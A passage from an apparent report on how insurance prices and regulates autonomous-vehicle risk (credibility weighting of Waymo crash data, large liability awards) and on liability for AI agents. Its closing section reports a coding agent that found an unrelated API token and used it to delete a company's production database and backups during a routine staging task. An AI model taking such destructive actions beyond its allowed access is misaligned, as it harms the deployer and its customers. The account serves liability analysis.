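Compulsory insurance contributed most clearly by producing data on human drivers. Nearly every American state requires drivers to carry liability cover, so insurers hold claims from careless drivers as well as from the cautious ones who might have bought it anyway. Without that requirement, Swiss Re would have had a less representative group to compare with Waymo. Insurers also paid for the IIHS study because they wanted to know the answer, though no law required it. But their data on human claims lacks good mileage figures, because drivers can satisfy the law by holding a policy without reporting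 how far they drive.

Cruise, like Waymo, had to show California that it could pay $5 million in claims. It also had to report its crashes to NHTSA, but neither requirement gave the public a crash rate for Cruise. Teoh and colleagues recommend making every company report its miles each month, by location and by whether a person was supervising, which would give regulators and insurers the missing mileage data. An insurer that gets the same figures from a fleet it covers has little reason to publish them, because a competitor could use them to offer the fleet a lower price.

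## Turning a thin record into a rate

An insurer that obtains a fleet's mileage can calculate its crash rate, but a new fleet's rate may reflect luck as much as the quality of its software. An insurer that based premiums on that rate alone would charge too little after a lucky year and too much after an unlucky one. Actuaries use credibility theory to choose a rate between the fleet's own and the average for similar fleets.

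### The credibility formula

The method combines a customer's own record with the average for a wider group:

Rate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × group average

Z is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1. A customer with no record has a weight of 0 and pays the group average. The standard formula, which Hans Bühlmann and Erwin Straub published in 1970, makes the weight rise with exposure:

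Z = exposure ÷ (exposure + K)

K is the exposure at which the customer's own record and the group average count equally. If K is 10 million miles, a fleet's own record gets a weight of 0.5 after 10 million miles and 0.9 after 90 million.

Actuaries estimate K by dividing the variation in each customer's results from one period to the next, adjusted for exposure, by the variation in underlying rates between customers. If all fleets were equally safe, differences between their records would be luck, K would be infinite, and every fleet should pay the average. K is small when fleets differ widely and each one's results are steady, so even a short record is informative.

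The formula assumes that past and future miles carry the same risk. The 2026 review *The Role of Insurance in Power-System Risk Management* notes that the weight should grow with comparable experience, and that past experience may become less representative when the risk is changing.

### Waymo's record in four cities

*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applied the formula to 648 Waymo crashes reported to NHTSA between June 2025 and April 2026. An operational design domain is the set of places and conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Jang estimated that Waymo's taxis drove about 116 million miles in the four cities over that period, which gives 5.59 reported crashes per million miles.

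| City | Crashes | Estimated miles (millions) | Own rate, per million miles | Z | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.394 | 6.14 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.455 | 4.37 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.315 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 74 | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.115 | 6.12 |

For San Francisco, the calculation is:

0.394 × 6.98 + 0.606 × 5.59 = 6.14 crashes per million miles

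Blending changes a city's rate most when that city is far from the average. It raises Phoenix's rate by half, and it lowers Austin's by 40% because Austin's short record gets a weight of only 0.115.

The published weights imply that K is about 56 million miles. A weight of 0.9 requires nine times K, or about 500 million miles driven in one city while the risk stays the same. Waymo drove about 53 million miles in the San Francisco area in the year to June 2026. At that pace, 500 million miles would take nearly ten years, and Waymo would replace its software many times in that period.

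### Each software release is a new risk

K is so large because the rate appeared to vary widely within each city. Jang measured the variation between quarters and software versions and found much more than chance would produce. If chance alone had caused the variation, the same city totals would imply a K of about 0.7 million miles, and San Francisco's weight would be 0.98.

Some of that variation could come from software updates, so Jang also built a fuller model that estimates separate effects for the city and the software version. That model gives almost full weight to the combinations of city and version with the most crashes. The same San Francisco record can therefore get a weight of 0.39 or nearly 1, depending on whether the insurer treats software changes as noise or accounts for them.

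Public data are too coarse to account properly for software changes. Jang found only three software versions in the crash reports, and one accounted for about 99% of the crashes, leaving only six or seven for the other two. Waymo issued its school-bus update and the later fix during this period, so a single version label probably covers software that behaved differently. Jang explains how the miles were divided among cities but not among versions, so the crash rate of each version remains unknown.

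Waymo's safety figures combine all its software releases. Waymo argues that splitting the miles into smaller groups reduces statistical power, and that researchers commonly combine several manufacturers' versions of a technology such as automatic braking. Combining releases is reasonable for judging how the taxis have affected road safety so far. But an insurer has to price the risk of next year's software, which may not resemble the average of earlier releases.

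With data from the operator, an insurer could treat each release as a new customer in a group of earlier releases. Suppose a new release has 20 crashes in its first 2 million miles, or 10 per million, and the group average is 5.59 per million. If past releases had differed little, K might be 18 million miles. The new release's own record would get a weight of 0.1, and its rate would be 6.0. If past releases had differed a lot, K might be 2 million miles, which would give a weight of 0.5 and a rate of 7.8. To choose between these values, the insurer would need miles and crashes for many past releases. It could also reset the rate after each major release instead of once a year.

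### Pricing a city with no record

A fleet entering a new city has a weight of zero there, so the formula gives it the average rate from the cities where it already operates. But a company chooses where to expand, and the new city may have busier pavements, worse weather or more complicated junctions than the others. The average rate from Phoenix, Austin, Los Angeles and San Francisco could be a poor guide to the rate in Boston.

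Jang tried to improve on the average by giving more weight to similar cities. The method divides seven cities into 5,239 small areas and describes each by its roads, land use, population and crash history. A machine-learning model then places areas close together if human drivers crash at similar rates in them. On the resulting similarity scale, where 1 means identical, Boston scores 0.87 against San Francisco, and Miami scores 0.80. Denver's closest match is Austin, at 0.76.

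| City | Middle forecast, crashes per million miles | 95% range | Claims cost of 10 million miles: low, middle, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.28 | $3,300, $27,000, $191,000 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.05 to 11.3 | $1,000, $16,000, $262,000 |
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.94 | $4,700, $23,000, $91,000 |

The costs in the last column are illustrative. They are based on an assumed average claim of $30,000 and an assumed one liability claim for every 13 reported crashes, which is roughly the ratio between Jang's crash rate and Waymo's earlier claims rate.

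If the true rate were at the top of the range, an insurer that charged the middle figure would collect about a seventh of what it needed in Boston and about a seventeenth in Miami. A quote for either city would therefore depend mostly on how much uncertainty the insurer was willing to accept.

The middle figure is also too low as a pure premium because the range extends much further above it than below, which raises the average. If the forecasts follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as they roughly appear to, the average is about 2.0 crashes per million miles for Boston, 1.8 for Miami and 1.3 for Denver. Miami has the lowest middle forecast, but its pure premium should be higher than Denver's because so little is known about it.

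Jang calculated how the forecasts would change after a first million miles. With no crashes, Miami's middle forecast would fall from 0.68 to 0.30, and with three it would rise to 2.13. Waymo drove more than 10 million miles in Austin in the first half of 2026, or about a million every two and a half weeks. An insurer covering a launch on that scale could start with a cautious rate and revise it within a few months.

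### Why the forecasts are too low

All three middle forecasts are near 1 reported crash per million miles, although Waymo's taxis averaged 5.59 in the cities where they already drove, and no city's rate was below 2.90. The forecasts are low because Jang's formula for a new city leaves out the factor for the software version. The full model multiplies a baseline of about 1.02 crashes per million miles by factors for the city and the software version. The factor for the version in use during nearly all the crashes is about 6.1, and 1.02 × 6.1 = 6.2, close to the observed average.

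The published forecasts therefore describe a hypothetical average version rather than the one named in almost all the reports. Restoring the missing factor gives middle forecasts of roughly 7.2 for Boston, 4.2 for Miami and 6.0 for Denver. In the illustration, the middle cost of 10 million miles in Boston would rise from $27,000 to about $166,000.

Leaving out the factor might make sense if the insurer didn't know which version would run in Boston, but then the range should be wider. Jang's own estimate of how much versions differ allows for a rate about seven times higher or lower. The error also affects the example of the first million miles. Jang treats three crashes as a bad result, but a fleet with Waymo's average record would typically have five or six.

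### Checking the mileage

The rates for the existing cities have a separate problem. Jang interpolated Waymo's total mileage between a few dates and divided the result among the cities by each one's share of all the miles Waymo had ever driven. Phoenix has a large share of those miles because Waymo started there early, but its share of recent driving is much smaller.

Waymo's published city totals allow a better estimate. EVMagz reported the totals for June 2025, and Waymo has since published them for December 2025 and June 2026. The table below uses these totals to estimate the miles driven in the ten months to the end of April 2026, assuming that miles accumulated evenly from January to June 2026.

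| City | Jang's miles (millions) | Revised miles (millions) | Jang's crash rate | Revised crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 42.9 | 6.98 | 5.9 |
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 37.9 | 2.90 | 3.5 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 40.9 | 7.23 | 4.5 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 14.4 | 10.15 | 5.1 |
| All | 116.0 | 136.1 | 5.59 | 4.8 |

The revised figures are approximate, but Jang's allocation cannot be right. It gives Phoenix 46.6 million miles in about ten months, more than Waymo drove there in the 12 months to June 2026. It also gives Austin fewer miles for the whole period than Waymo drove there in the second half of 2025.

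The correction removes most of the difference between cities. In Jang's figures, Austin's crash rate is 3.5 times that of Phoenix. In the revised figures, the highest rate, San Francisco's, is 1.7 times the lowest, and Austin is close to the average. An insurer using the original figures would have charged too much in Austin and too little in Phoenix. K would also need to be re-estimated.

The mileage error also weakens Jang's test of the similarity method. The test hid one city at a time and predicted its crashes from the other three. Models that let cities differ did far better than one that gave them all the same rate, but many of those differences came from the mileage estimates. The similarity method did slightly worse than a simpler model that treated the cities as unrelated. Jang's simulations suggest that a reliable test would need about twelve cities, assuming the similarities are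 real.

Jang's rates also count reported crashes, which far outnumber claims. Waymo estimates that 41% of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Jang acknowledges that an insurer would have to use its own claims data instead. The factor of 13 used above may not hold in a new city, because drivers there may be more or less likely to rear-end a taxi or to sue after a minor bump.

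Jang wrote the paper alone, and a second person checking the forecasts against the observed rates might have caught the missing factor. The credibility formula is sound, and an insurer could use it with better data but should not copy these rates into a quote.

### What a claim costs

The pure premium also depends on severity, and the cost of injury claims has been rising quickly for all drivers. MoneyGeek's *Auto Claims Are Down. Injury Payouts Are Up* cites data from CCC, a claims technology company, showing an average payout of $29,100 per injured person in the second quarter of 2025, up 36% since late 2020. Sedgwick (2026), which handles claims for insurers and businesses, found that its average injury claim cost rose 14.5% a year over four years, or about 72% in total. An insurer that priced next year's claims at their old cost would undercharge even if its frequency estimate were exact.

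Bahnsen (2026), an analyst at CCC, found that injuries accounted for 52.3% of the combined cost of injury and vehicle damage claims in 2025, although there was only one injury claim for every four damage claims. Costly sensors may also make damage to automated vehicles more expensive, and Insurance Business' *Robotaxi incidents put autonomous vehicle risk models under pressure* quotes the view that this could offset the savings from fewer accidents. The extra cost falls mainly on cover for the vehicle itself, because a fleet's liability policy pays for the other party's car.

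There is little public evidence on the size of injury claims against driverless fleets. The two injury claims against Waymo in the Swiss Re study were still open. Cruise's reported settlement with the woman its taxi dragged was roughly 300 to 400 times the average payout. Her injuries were unusual, and Cruise's conduct afterwards gave it a strong reason to settle.

The largest known award came from a crash involving a driver-assistance system. In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*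 (2026), the jury awarded $42.6 million in compensatory damages against Tesla and $200 million in punitive damages.

Electrek (2026) reported that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that three states have asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That limit would reduce the total to about $170 million. The main trade association of American property and casualty insurers joined the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's separate brief supporting Tesla (*U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit*).

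Waymo's claims record shows how much one such award could matter. Waymo avoided 24 injury claims over 25.3 million miles, which at $29,100 each saved about $27,600 per million miles. EVwire reported in 2026 that Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, or about 208 million a year.

| Loss | Miles of savings needed to cover it | Time at 4 million miles a week |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million, the cover California requires | 181 million | 10 months |
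| $42.6 million, Tesla's share of the compensation | 1.5 billion | 7 years |
| $243 million, the full verdict against Tesla | 8.8 billion | 42 years |

A driverless taxi company might face a larger award than Tesla did because it would have no driver to share the blame. The jury put the victims' total compensation at about $129 million before dividing it between Tesla and the driver. But the award might be smaller, because the case against Tesla depended partly on how it had advertised a system that still needed an attentive driver, and that argument would not apply to a driverless taxi. Punitive damages also depend on the company's conduct, and many American states restrict insurance against them.

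Trials are also a biased sample of severity, because companies settle most cases. Tesla settled one suit over a fatal crash involving its Full Self-Driving system (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026) and another over a fatal Autopilot crash into a fire truck (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). An insurer that knew only the verdicts would overestimate the size of the typical claim, but it could not learn the true size from confidential settlements.

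A fleet's own record provides almost no information about losses this rare. Suppose a fleet had driven 271 million miles, Waymo's total to June 2026, without a $42.6 million loss. At the 95% level, that record would still be consistent with one such loss every 90 million miles, which would add 47 cents a mile to the pure premium. By comparison, ordinary injury claims at Waymo's rate and the average payout cost about a quarter of a cent a mile.

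Insurers usually cap the large claims in each customer's record and charge everyone in the group a share of the cost above the cap. In credibility terms, the fleet's own experience of very large losses gets a weight close to zero. The group of human drivers is enormous, but its record may be a poor guide to what a jury would award against a technology company. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Developing News* cites the Tesla verdict as an example of the higher cost per claim that actuaries may have to consider as claims move from drivers to manufacturers.

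An insurer can protect itself by limiting what the policy pays. With a $5 million limit, it could estimate its worst loss from one crash fairly well, even if it could not predict the verdict. The fleet's owner would have to pay any damages above the limit, and if the owner could not, the victim would not be paid in full.

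## Using premiums to make vehicles safer

If a premium falls when the risk falls, whoever pays it has a reason to reduce the risk. Suppose a driverless taxi fleet has expected claims of $300,000 a year, and new braking software costing $50,000 a year would prevent a third of them. If the insurer cut the premium by the $100,000 a year it expected to save, the operator would install the software and save $50,000 a year overall. If the software cost $150,000 a year, the operator would not install it.

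But the insurer has to be able to detect the improvement, and legal scholars disagree about how often insurers make their customers safer.

### The case for insurers as regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can sometimes regulate risky behaviour better than governments. An insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk, so it has a strong reason to collect good information. They compare the premium to a Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to others. While a regulator has to decide whether everyone must fit a safety device, an insurer can offer a discount that matches the device's effect and let each customer decide whether the device is worth the cost.

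*Regulation by Liability Insurance*, by Baker and Swedloff, lists pricing as only one of seven ways in which liability insurers regulate their customers. Others include loss prevention services, research and dealings with public regulators. In a shorter version of their article for the Cato Institute, Ben-Shahar and Logue describe insurers that send engineers to inspect landfills and advise employers on training. They also describe discounts, often of 20%, for cars with Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover stolen vehicles. The transmitters also deter thieves from stealing other people's cars, a benefit that an insurer covering many cars has reason to pay for but a single owner does not.

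Ben-Shahar and Logue's most useful evidence for a taxi fleet comes from workers' compensation, the American insurance for workplace injuries. Insurers adjust each employer's premium to its own claims, a practice called experience rating. They report "some direct evidence" that experience rating made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. Credibility theory may explain the difference. Insurers give more weight to a large employer's own record, so its premium falls further when it prevents injuries. A taxi company that writes its own software can change how its cars drive, much as an employer can change how its staff work.

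### What insurers may lack

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this view is too optimistic. Insurance makes people less careful, and they argue that most of what insurers do about it only limits the damage. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, says that insurance reduces harm only if insurers prevent more losses than the cover encourages. Trout notes that critics can cite insurers that underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

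Insurers often lack the mileage data to tell whether a software update made vehicles safer. They may also lack power over the company that could reduce the risk. The insurer of a private car has no contract with the software developer. A fleet's insurer has a contract with the operator, but if it demands an expensive change, the operator can switch to an insurer that doesn't.

Insurers have mixed motives for making driving safer, because a large fall in risk would shrink their industry's income. In the earlier example of a human driver, the $480 premium contained $360 for expected losses and a loading of $120 for expenses and profit. If the risk fell by 80% and the loading stayed at a quarter of the premium, the premium would fall to $96 and the loading to $24. *The Dark Side of Insurance* goes further and argues that insurers have incentives to work together to keep risks high.

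Competition makes that hard to sustain. Once an insurer has collected a year's premium, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing crashes, and an insurer with safer customers can undercut its rivals. American motor insurers have lobbied for mandatory airbags and paid for crash-test ratings. A more ordinary problem is that safety research also helps competitors. An insurer that spent $1 million finding a braking fault would bear the whole cost, but every insurer of the affected cars would have fewer claims. Insurers get round this by sharing the cost, as they do through the IIHS.

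Trout expects insurance to do the most good where customers and courts put too little pressure on a company to be safe, particularly when an accident could cost more than the company owns. Passengers who think a taxi service is dangerous can use another one, but a cyclist has no say in which company's taxis are on the road. If Trout is right, insurers would help most by preventing rare, severe injuries to bystanders, which are also the losses they find hardest to predict from a fleet's record.

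### Publishing the premium

Disclosing premiums to customers could also influence developers. In 2017 the legal scholar Mark Geistfeld proposed that manufacturers of automated vehicles should tell buyers the annual premium that insurers calculate from the whole fleet's crash data.

Geistfeld's proposal would give manufacturers legal protection in return. A manufacturer would meet its duty to design a reasonably safe system by showing in testing that its fleet was at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles. It would meet its duty to warn about the remaining risk by disclosing the premium. It would still be liable for faulty hardware, programming errors and, in most cases, hacking, but not usually for a crash in which the system worked as designed.

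The differences in price could be too small to affect which car people buy, even though most buyers would find a price easier to compare than a table of crash rates. At Waymo's rate of injury claims, and with the average payout of $29,100 used earlier, injury claims would cost about $28 a year for a car driven 12,000 miles. They would cost about $55 for a system that hurt people twice as often. Few people would choose a different car to save less than $30 a year. The proposal would also have removed some of the lawsuits that might otherwise push the developer to improve.

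The published figure would also have to separate the software's effect from everything else that affects a premium. A safe car with expensive sensors could cost more to insure than a more dangerous one that is cheap to repair. Publishing only the expected cost of injuries to other people, for cars driven the same distance in the same city, would avoid that problem. Insurers would have to revise the figure after each major software update.

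### Private owners

In January 2026 the American insurer Lemonade cut its per-mile rates by about half for Tesla owners while they use Full Self-Driving (FSD), which is a driver-assistance system despite its name. Bloomberg's *Insurer Lemonade Pitches Tesla Drivers Cheaper Rates for FSD Use* (2026) reported that the discount was due to start in Arizona that month and in Oregon in February. Insurance Journal's *Insurtech Lemonade Starts Autonomous Car Product With Tesla’s Data* (2026) reported that Lemonade uses data from Tesla to tell which miles the system drove. A rule limited to crash claims would not give insurers this mileage data.

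Halving the rate for miles driven with FSD on cuts the total bill by less than half. The discount applies to pay-per-mile policies, which NerdWallet's *Lemonade Auto Insurance Review 2026* describes as a base charge plus, typically, a few cents a mile. Suppose an owner pays a base charge of $40 a month plus 6 cents a mile, and drives 1,000 miles a month, half of them with FSD on. The discount lowers the monthly bill from $100 to $85.

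Without the discount: $40 + 1,000 × $0.06 = $100

With the discount: $40 + 500 × $0.06 + 500 × $0.03 = $85

The owner can earn the discount by using the system more, but only Tesla can improve the software. A lower insurance bill may help Tesla sell the feature, and Lemonade (2026) expects to cut rates further as Tesla releases updates. If Lemonade based those cuts on measured improvements in each version, Tesla would have a commercial reason to reduce crashes. But if Lemonade cut rates because it expected an update to help, owners would get the discount before anyone knew whether the update had helped.

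Lemonade attributes the lower rates to data showing much less risk while FSD is on. Risk could be lower with FSD on even if the software prevented no crashes. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million on city streets, whether a person or the software is driving. If owners use FSD on motorways and drive themselves in cities, the crash rate with FSD on will be a third of the rate with it off. A discount for FSD miles would then be accurate, but only because motorways are safer. If the discount persuaded owners to use FSD in cities too, they would pay a rate based on motorway driving for miles with three times the crash risk.

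Insurers' claims data support some assistance features much better than others. The Highway Loss Data Institute, the IIHS's sister organisation, found that cars with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking had about 14% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles and about 24% fewer injury claims from people in other vehicles. In 2024, however, the two institutes found no convincing evidence that systems that also steer for the driver prevented additional crashes. They studied BMW and Nissan systems, so the finding does not show how well FSD works, but it is a reason to want more than Tesla's data before crediting FSD with a 50% reduction.

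Emergency braking spread mainly through an agreement with carmakers rather than through premium discounts. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and the IIHS that they would make it standard on nearly all new American cars by September 2022. Insurers influenced the design of those cars through research, ratings and negotiation. Premium discounts for owners would have had to influence millions of separate decisions about which car to buy.

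### Fleets that buy cover

A driverless taxi company that writes its own software can respond to a higher premium by changing that software. Waymo buys at least some of its insurance from outside companies. According to Fortune (2025), Gode, its head of risk and insurance, compared its cover to a taxi firm's policy, which insures the vehicles as a group. A Waymo job advertisement from December 2025, *Insurance Risk Manager*, mentions "large, complex insurance renewals". Waymo also has a policy from a third-party insurer that pays riders' medical bills for up to three years after an accident.

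The prices are harder to find. *Waymo's Driverless Application Is Scrubbed of Insurance Details* (Miller, 2018) reported that California had removed the names of Waymo's insurers and the policy limits from documents about a test fleet of 39 minivans. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group that objected, said Waymo had called the details trade secrets. Without the price and the terms, outsiders cannot tell whether Waymo's premium followed its safety record.

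Ordinary injury claims probably cost too little to influence the engineers of a fleet as safe as Waymo's. With the claim rate and payout used above, Waymo's claims would total about $480,000 a year at its 2026 mileage. Halving them would save $240,000 a year, only a little more than the $200,000 top salary in the job advertisement.

Very large awards could matter far more. The earlier calculation put the cost of losses of $42.6 million at up to 47 cents a mile, or about $98 million a year at Waymo's mileage. But a fleet's own record gets almost no weight in pricing losses this rare, so a safer year would barely change that part of the premium.

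An insurer can avoid this problem by setting conditions and looking at more than claims. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* suggests that underwriters require operators to disclose release notes and agree to rules on software changes. It also suggests tracking incidents by software version and checking how operators reverse a faulty update. The insurer could then charge more, or refuse to renew the policy, after a run of school-bus violations.

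Uber's programme shows how the incentive from premiums can weaken before it reaches the developer. In March 2026 the insurance broker Marsh (2026) announced a single master policy for the developers, manufacturers, owners and fleet operators of automated vehicles on Uber's platform. Marsh promised "preferred rates" that reflect the vehicles' safety performance, but gave no figures.

A shared policy could avoid costly arguments about which partner caused a crash. Its effect on safety depends on how the partners divide the premium. Suppose two developers' vehicles each drive 10 million miles a year, with expected losses of 2 cents a mile for one developer and 6 cents for the other, and both pay the average of 4 cents. If the safer developer cuts its losses to 1 cent, it prevents $100,000 of claims. The shared rate falls to 3.5 cents, so each developer saves $50,000, although only one improved.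 With ten developers of equal size, the one that improved would keep $10,000. Charging each developer according to its own record would restore the incentive to improve, but an insurer would give little weight to a new developer's record.

### Fleets that insure themselves

A fleet that pays its own claims keeps all the money it saves by preventing them, and it gets that benefit immediately, without having to prove the improvement to an underwriter. An insured fleet may keep much less. If an insurer gives a fleet's own record a credibility weight of 0.39, the figure calculated for Waymo in San Francisco, a $100,000 fall in claims lowers the next premium by about $39,000 before loading. The fleet might recover more over several years, or persuade the insurer to recognise the improvement sooner.

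Laws in 38 American states specifically address liability cover for testing or operating automated vehicles, and many of these states accept self-insurance, deposits or surety bonds, according to Smith's *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance* (2026). Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Robotaxis Mean for Auto Insurance* predicts that the huge companies likely to own the cars and write the software will probably insure themselves. This prediction is an opinion about an industry that is still forming, and outside insurers already have some of the business, including from Waymo and Uber's partners.

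Many companies keep some of their risk and insure the rest. A fleet operator could pay the first $1 million of every claim and buy insurance for anything above that. It would then pay for nearly all ordinary crashes itself, and its insurer would rarely receive a claim. Waymo's job advertisement lists familiarity with "alternative risk transfer", a term that covers several substitutes for ordinary insurance. This is consistent with Waymo keeping part of its risk, but does not show how much.

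A company can also set up its own insurance subsidiary, called a captive. If the captive insures only its parent and doesn't pass the risk on to another insurer, the premium stays within the corporate group. The parent still bears the losses, but no outsider has checked the price. Trout's proposal to require insurance for developers of the most advanced AI would not accept coverage from such a captive.

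Large companies have reasons to buy insurance even when they can afford their losses. Trout explains that they often want the insurer's help with preventing losses and handling claims. An outside insurer may also have seen other fleets suffer similar failures that a self-insured company would have to discover for itself.

Self-insurance gives a company less incentive to prevent a disaster it could not pay for. A developer with $20 million in assets would lose no more than that in a crash that caused $100 million of harm, so it would have too little reason to spend money preventing the other $80 million. Requiring $5 million of cover, as California does, would not change that. A much higher requirement could, but only if an insurer could judge the risk of such a crash well enough to charge the developer less for reducing it.

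### Whether a cheaper premium changes how people drive

Telematics policies test most directly whether motor premiums change behaviour. The insurer records how a customer drives, through a phone or a device in the car, and offers a lower price for safer driving. Careful drivers are more likely to sign up, and drivers may also become more careful once they do, so studies of these policies have to separate the two effects.

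*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied a large American insurer that monitored new customers who agreed to it for a short period and used the results to set their later premiums. These customers were safer than those who refused. To find out whether monitoring also changed how they drove, the study compared their claims during monitoring with their claims after it ended, using unmonitored customers to account for other changes over time. Drivers were about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them.

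Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2019), in *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, found that customers of another telematics policy braked hard 21% less often after six months but did not drive fewer miles. Hard braking is an imperfect measure of crash risk, and customers had chosen to join, so this is weaker evidence than a change in claims would be. In a field experiment, Bolderdijk and colleagues (2011) offered a discount for keeping to the speed limit to young Dutch drivers, who then broke the limit less often.

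These results show that a price can change how people drive when they know that the insurer is monitoring them and know what will earn the discount. They also fit the result from workers' compensation. They are much weaker evidence about the owner of an automated car, who may be watching a film while the software drives. The closest equivalent for an automated fleet would be a discount for something that its engineers could change and the insurer could check, such as how the cars behave near a stopped school bus. No public study has measured the effect of such a discount.

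### Electrical fires and anaesthesia

Insurers have improved safety before by finding a cause of losses and promoting a specific remedy. In 1894 they founded Underwriters Laboratories to deal with the new hazards of electricity, according to Trout and colleagues. The laboratory tested electrical products against written standards and certified those that passed. An insurer or a building inspector could then ask for a certified product without repeating the test.

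Fire insurers shared the cost of testing and the benefit of fewer fires. Engineers already knew how to reduce the danger with better insulation and fuses. The hazard was also stable, because an overloaded wire heats up for the same reasons every year. A test therefore remained useful for as long as manufacturers made the product the same way, and the laboratory later sent inspectors to factories to check that they did.

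The anaesthesia project relied on malpractice insurers' files. In 1985 the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting details of closed claims, meaning those that insurers had finished handling. A single hospital might see very few disasters, but the same kinds recurred across the combined files. For example, staff sometimes put a breathing tube into the patient's gullet instead of the windpipe and did not notice in time.

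Monitors could catch many of these mistakes. A pulse oximeter measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath, which quickly shows whether the tube is in the right place. Reviewers of more than 1,000 claims thought additional monitoring could have prevented nearly a third of the injuries (Tinker et al., 1989). An insurer could reward doctors for using the monitors without waiting years to see whether their claims fell. The human body also doesn't change from one policy year to the next, so lessons from old claims still applied.

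The society adopted its first monitoring standards in 1986, when the claims project had barely started, so the project does not account for all of the fall in anaesthesia deaths described earlier. Insurers' discounts probably helped doctors adopt the monitors sooner, but no trial separated the effect of the discounts from that of the standards.

Automated driving lacks much of what made these projects work. There is little public data on mileage and software versions, an update can change the hazard overnight, and a fix may not last, as Waymo found with closed freeway lanes.

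Some road hazards stay the same when the software changes. A school bus has the same flashing lights and stop arm before and after an update, and traffic cones still mark a closed lane. Insurers could jointly pay for a set of tests based on such hazards, repeat them on each major release, and charge lower premiums when a release passed. That would give developers a reason to fix a fault before it caused a claim. The tests would have to change often enough that developers could not prepare for the specific tests alone. Even then, a system could fail in a situation as unusual as the Cruise crash, which testers might not think to include.

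## Deciding who answers for an AI agent and counting its failures

A developer has reason to fix a fault before it causes a claim only if the developer expects to answer for the damage. AI agents generally have no equivalent of Britain's authorised self-driving entity, and five parties can each control part of what causes an ordinary loss.

### One deleted database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

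The agent was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system that engineers use for testing. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token, a kind of password that lets one program give commands to another, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses. But Railway, the company that hosted the data, gave every such token full permissions, including deletion, and didn't ask for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

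The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the data a few days later, apparently in full, and changed its deletion policy, according to Tom's Hardware.

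| Role | In this case | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Anthropic | How the model behaves when it meets an obstacle |
| Agent maker | Cursor | The agent's standing instructions, its tools and when it must ask permission |
| Infrastructure provider | Railway | What the token could do, and where the backups were |
| Deployer | PocketOS | The files the agent could read, and any separate backups |
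| User | Whoever at PocketOS set the task | The request and the supervision |

Any of the companies could have prevented or reduced the loss. Crane, who had contacted lawyers, blames Cursor and Railway and leaves the question of Anthropic's responsibility for later. The account gives much less space to why PocketOS kept no recent backup elsewhere.

### What each company would owe

Suppose Railway had not recovered the data. In this invented case, PocketOS spends $60,000 on repairs, and lost bookings and extra work cost its customers $140,000.

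The rental businesses would claim against PocketOS first, because their contracts are with that company. PocketOS could not avoid liability by blaming the agent. Li explains that agents are not legal persons anywhere, so the law attributes their actions to their owners. When Air Canada's website chatbot gave a passenger wrong advice about refunds, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and made the airline pay. The employee who set the task would rarely owe anything, since employers are usually liable for mistakes their staff make at work.

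PocketOS would then try to recover money from its suppliers. Business software contracts commonly supply the product "as is", exclude liability for lost data and lost profits, and limit damages to about a year's fees. If PocketOS paid Cursor $2,400 a year under such a contract, it could recover at most $2,400 of the $200,000. An insurer that had paid PocketOS could recover no more than that, because it takes over PocketOS's rights, including this limit.

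Courts do not enforce every limit. English law requires a business's standard terms to be reasonable, and many American states will not let a contract protect a company from its own gross negligence. PocketOS could also argue that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions and that they failed. But a lawsuit could easily cost more than the loss.

The rental businesses never agreed to the suppliers' terms, so the limits would not bind them. But in Britain and the United States, negligence law generally does not let people recover purely financial losses from a company they have no contract with. A cyclist with a broken leg can sue whoever carelessly caused the injury, but a rental business that lost a Saturday's bookings can usually sue only PocketOS. If PocketOS's own contract limits what it owes, the rental businesses bear most of the $140,000, even though they did not choose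 the agent and may not have known about it.

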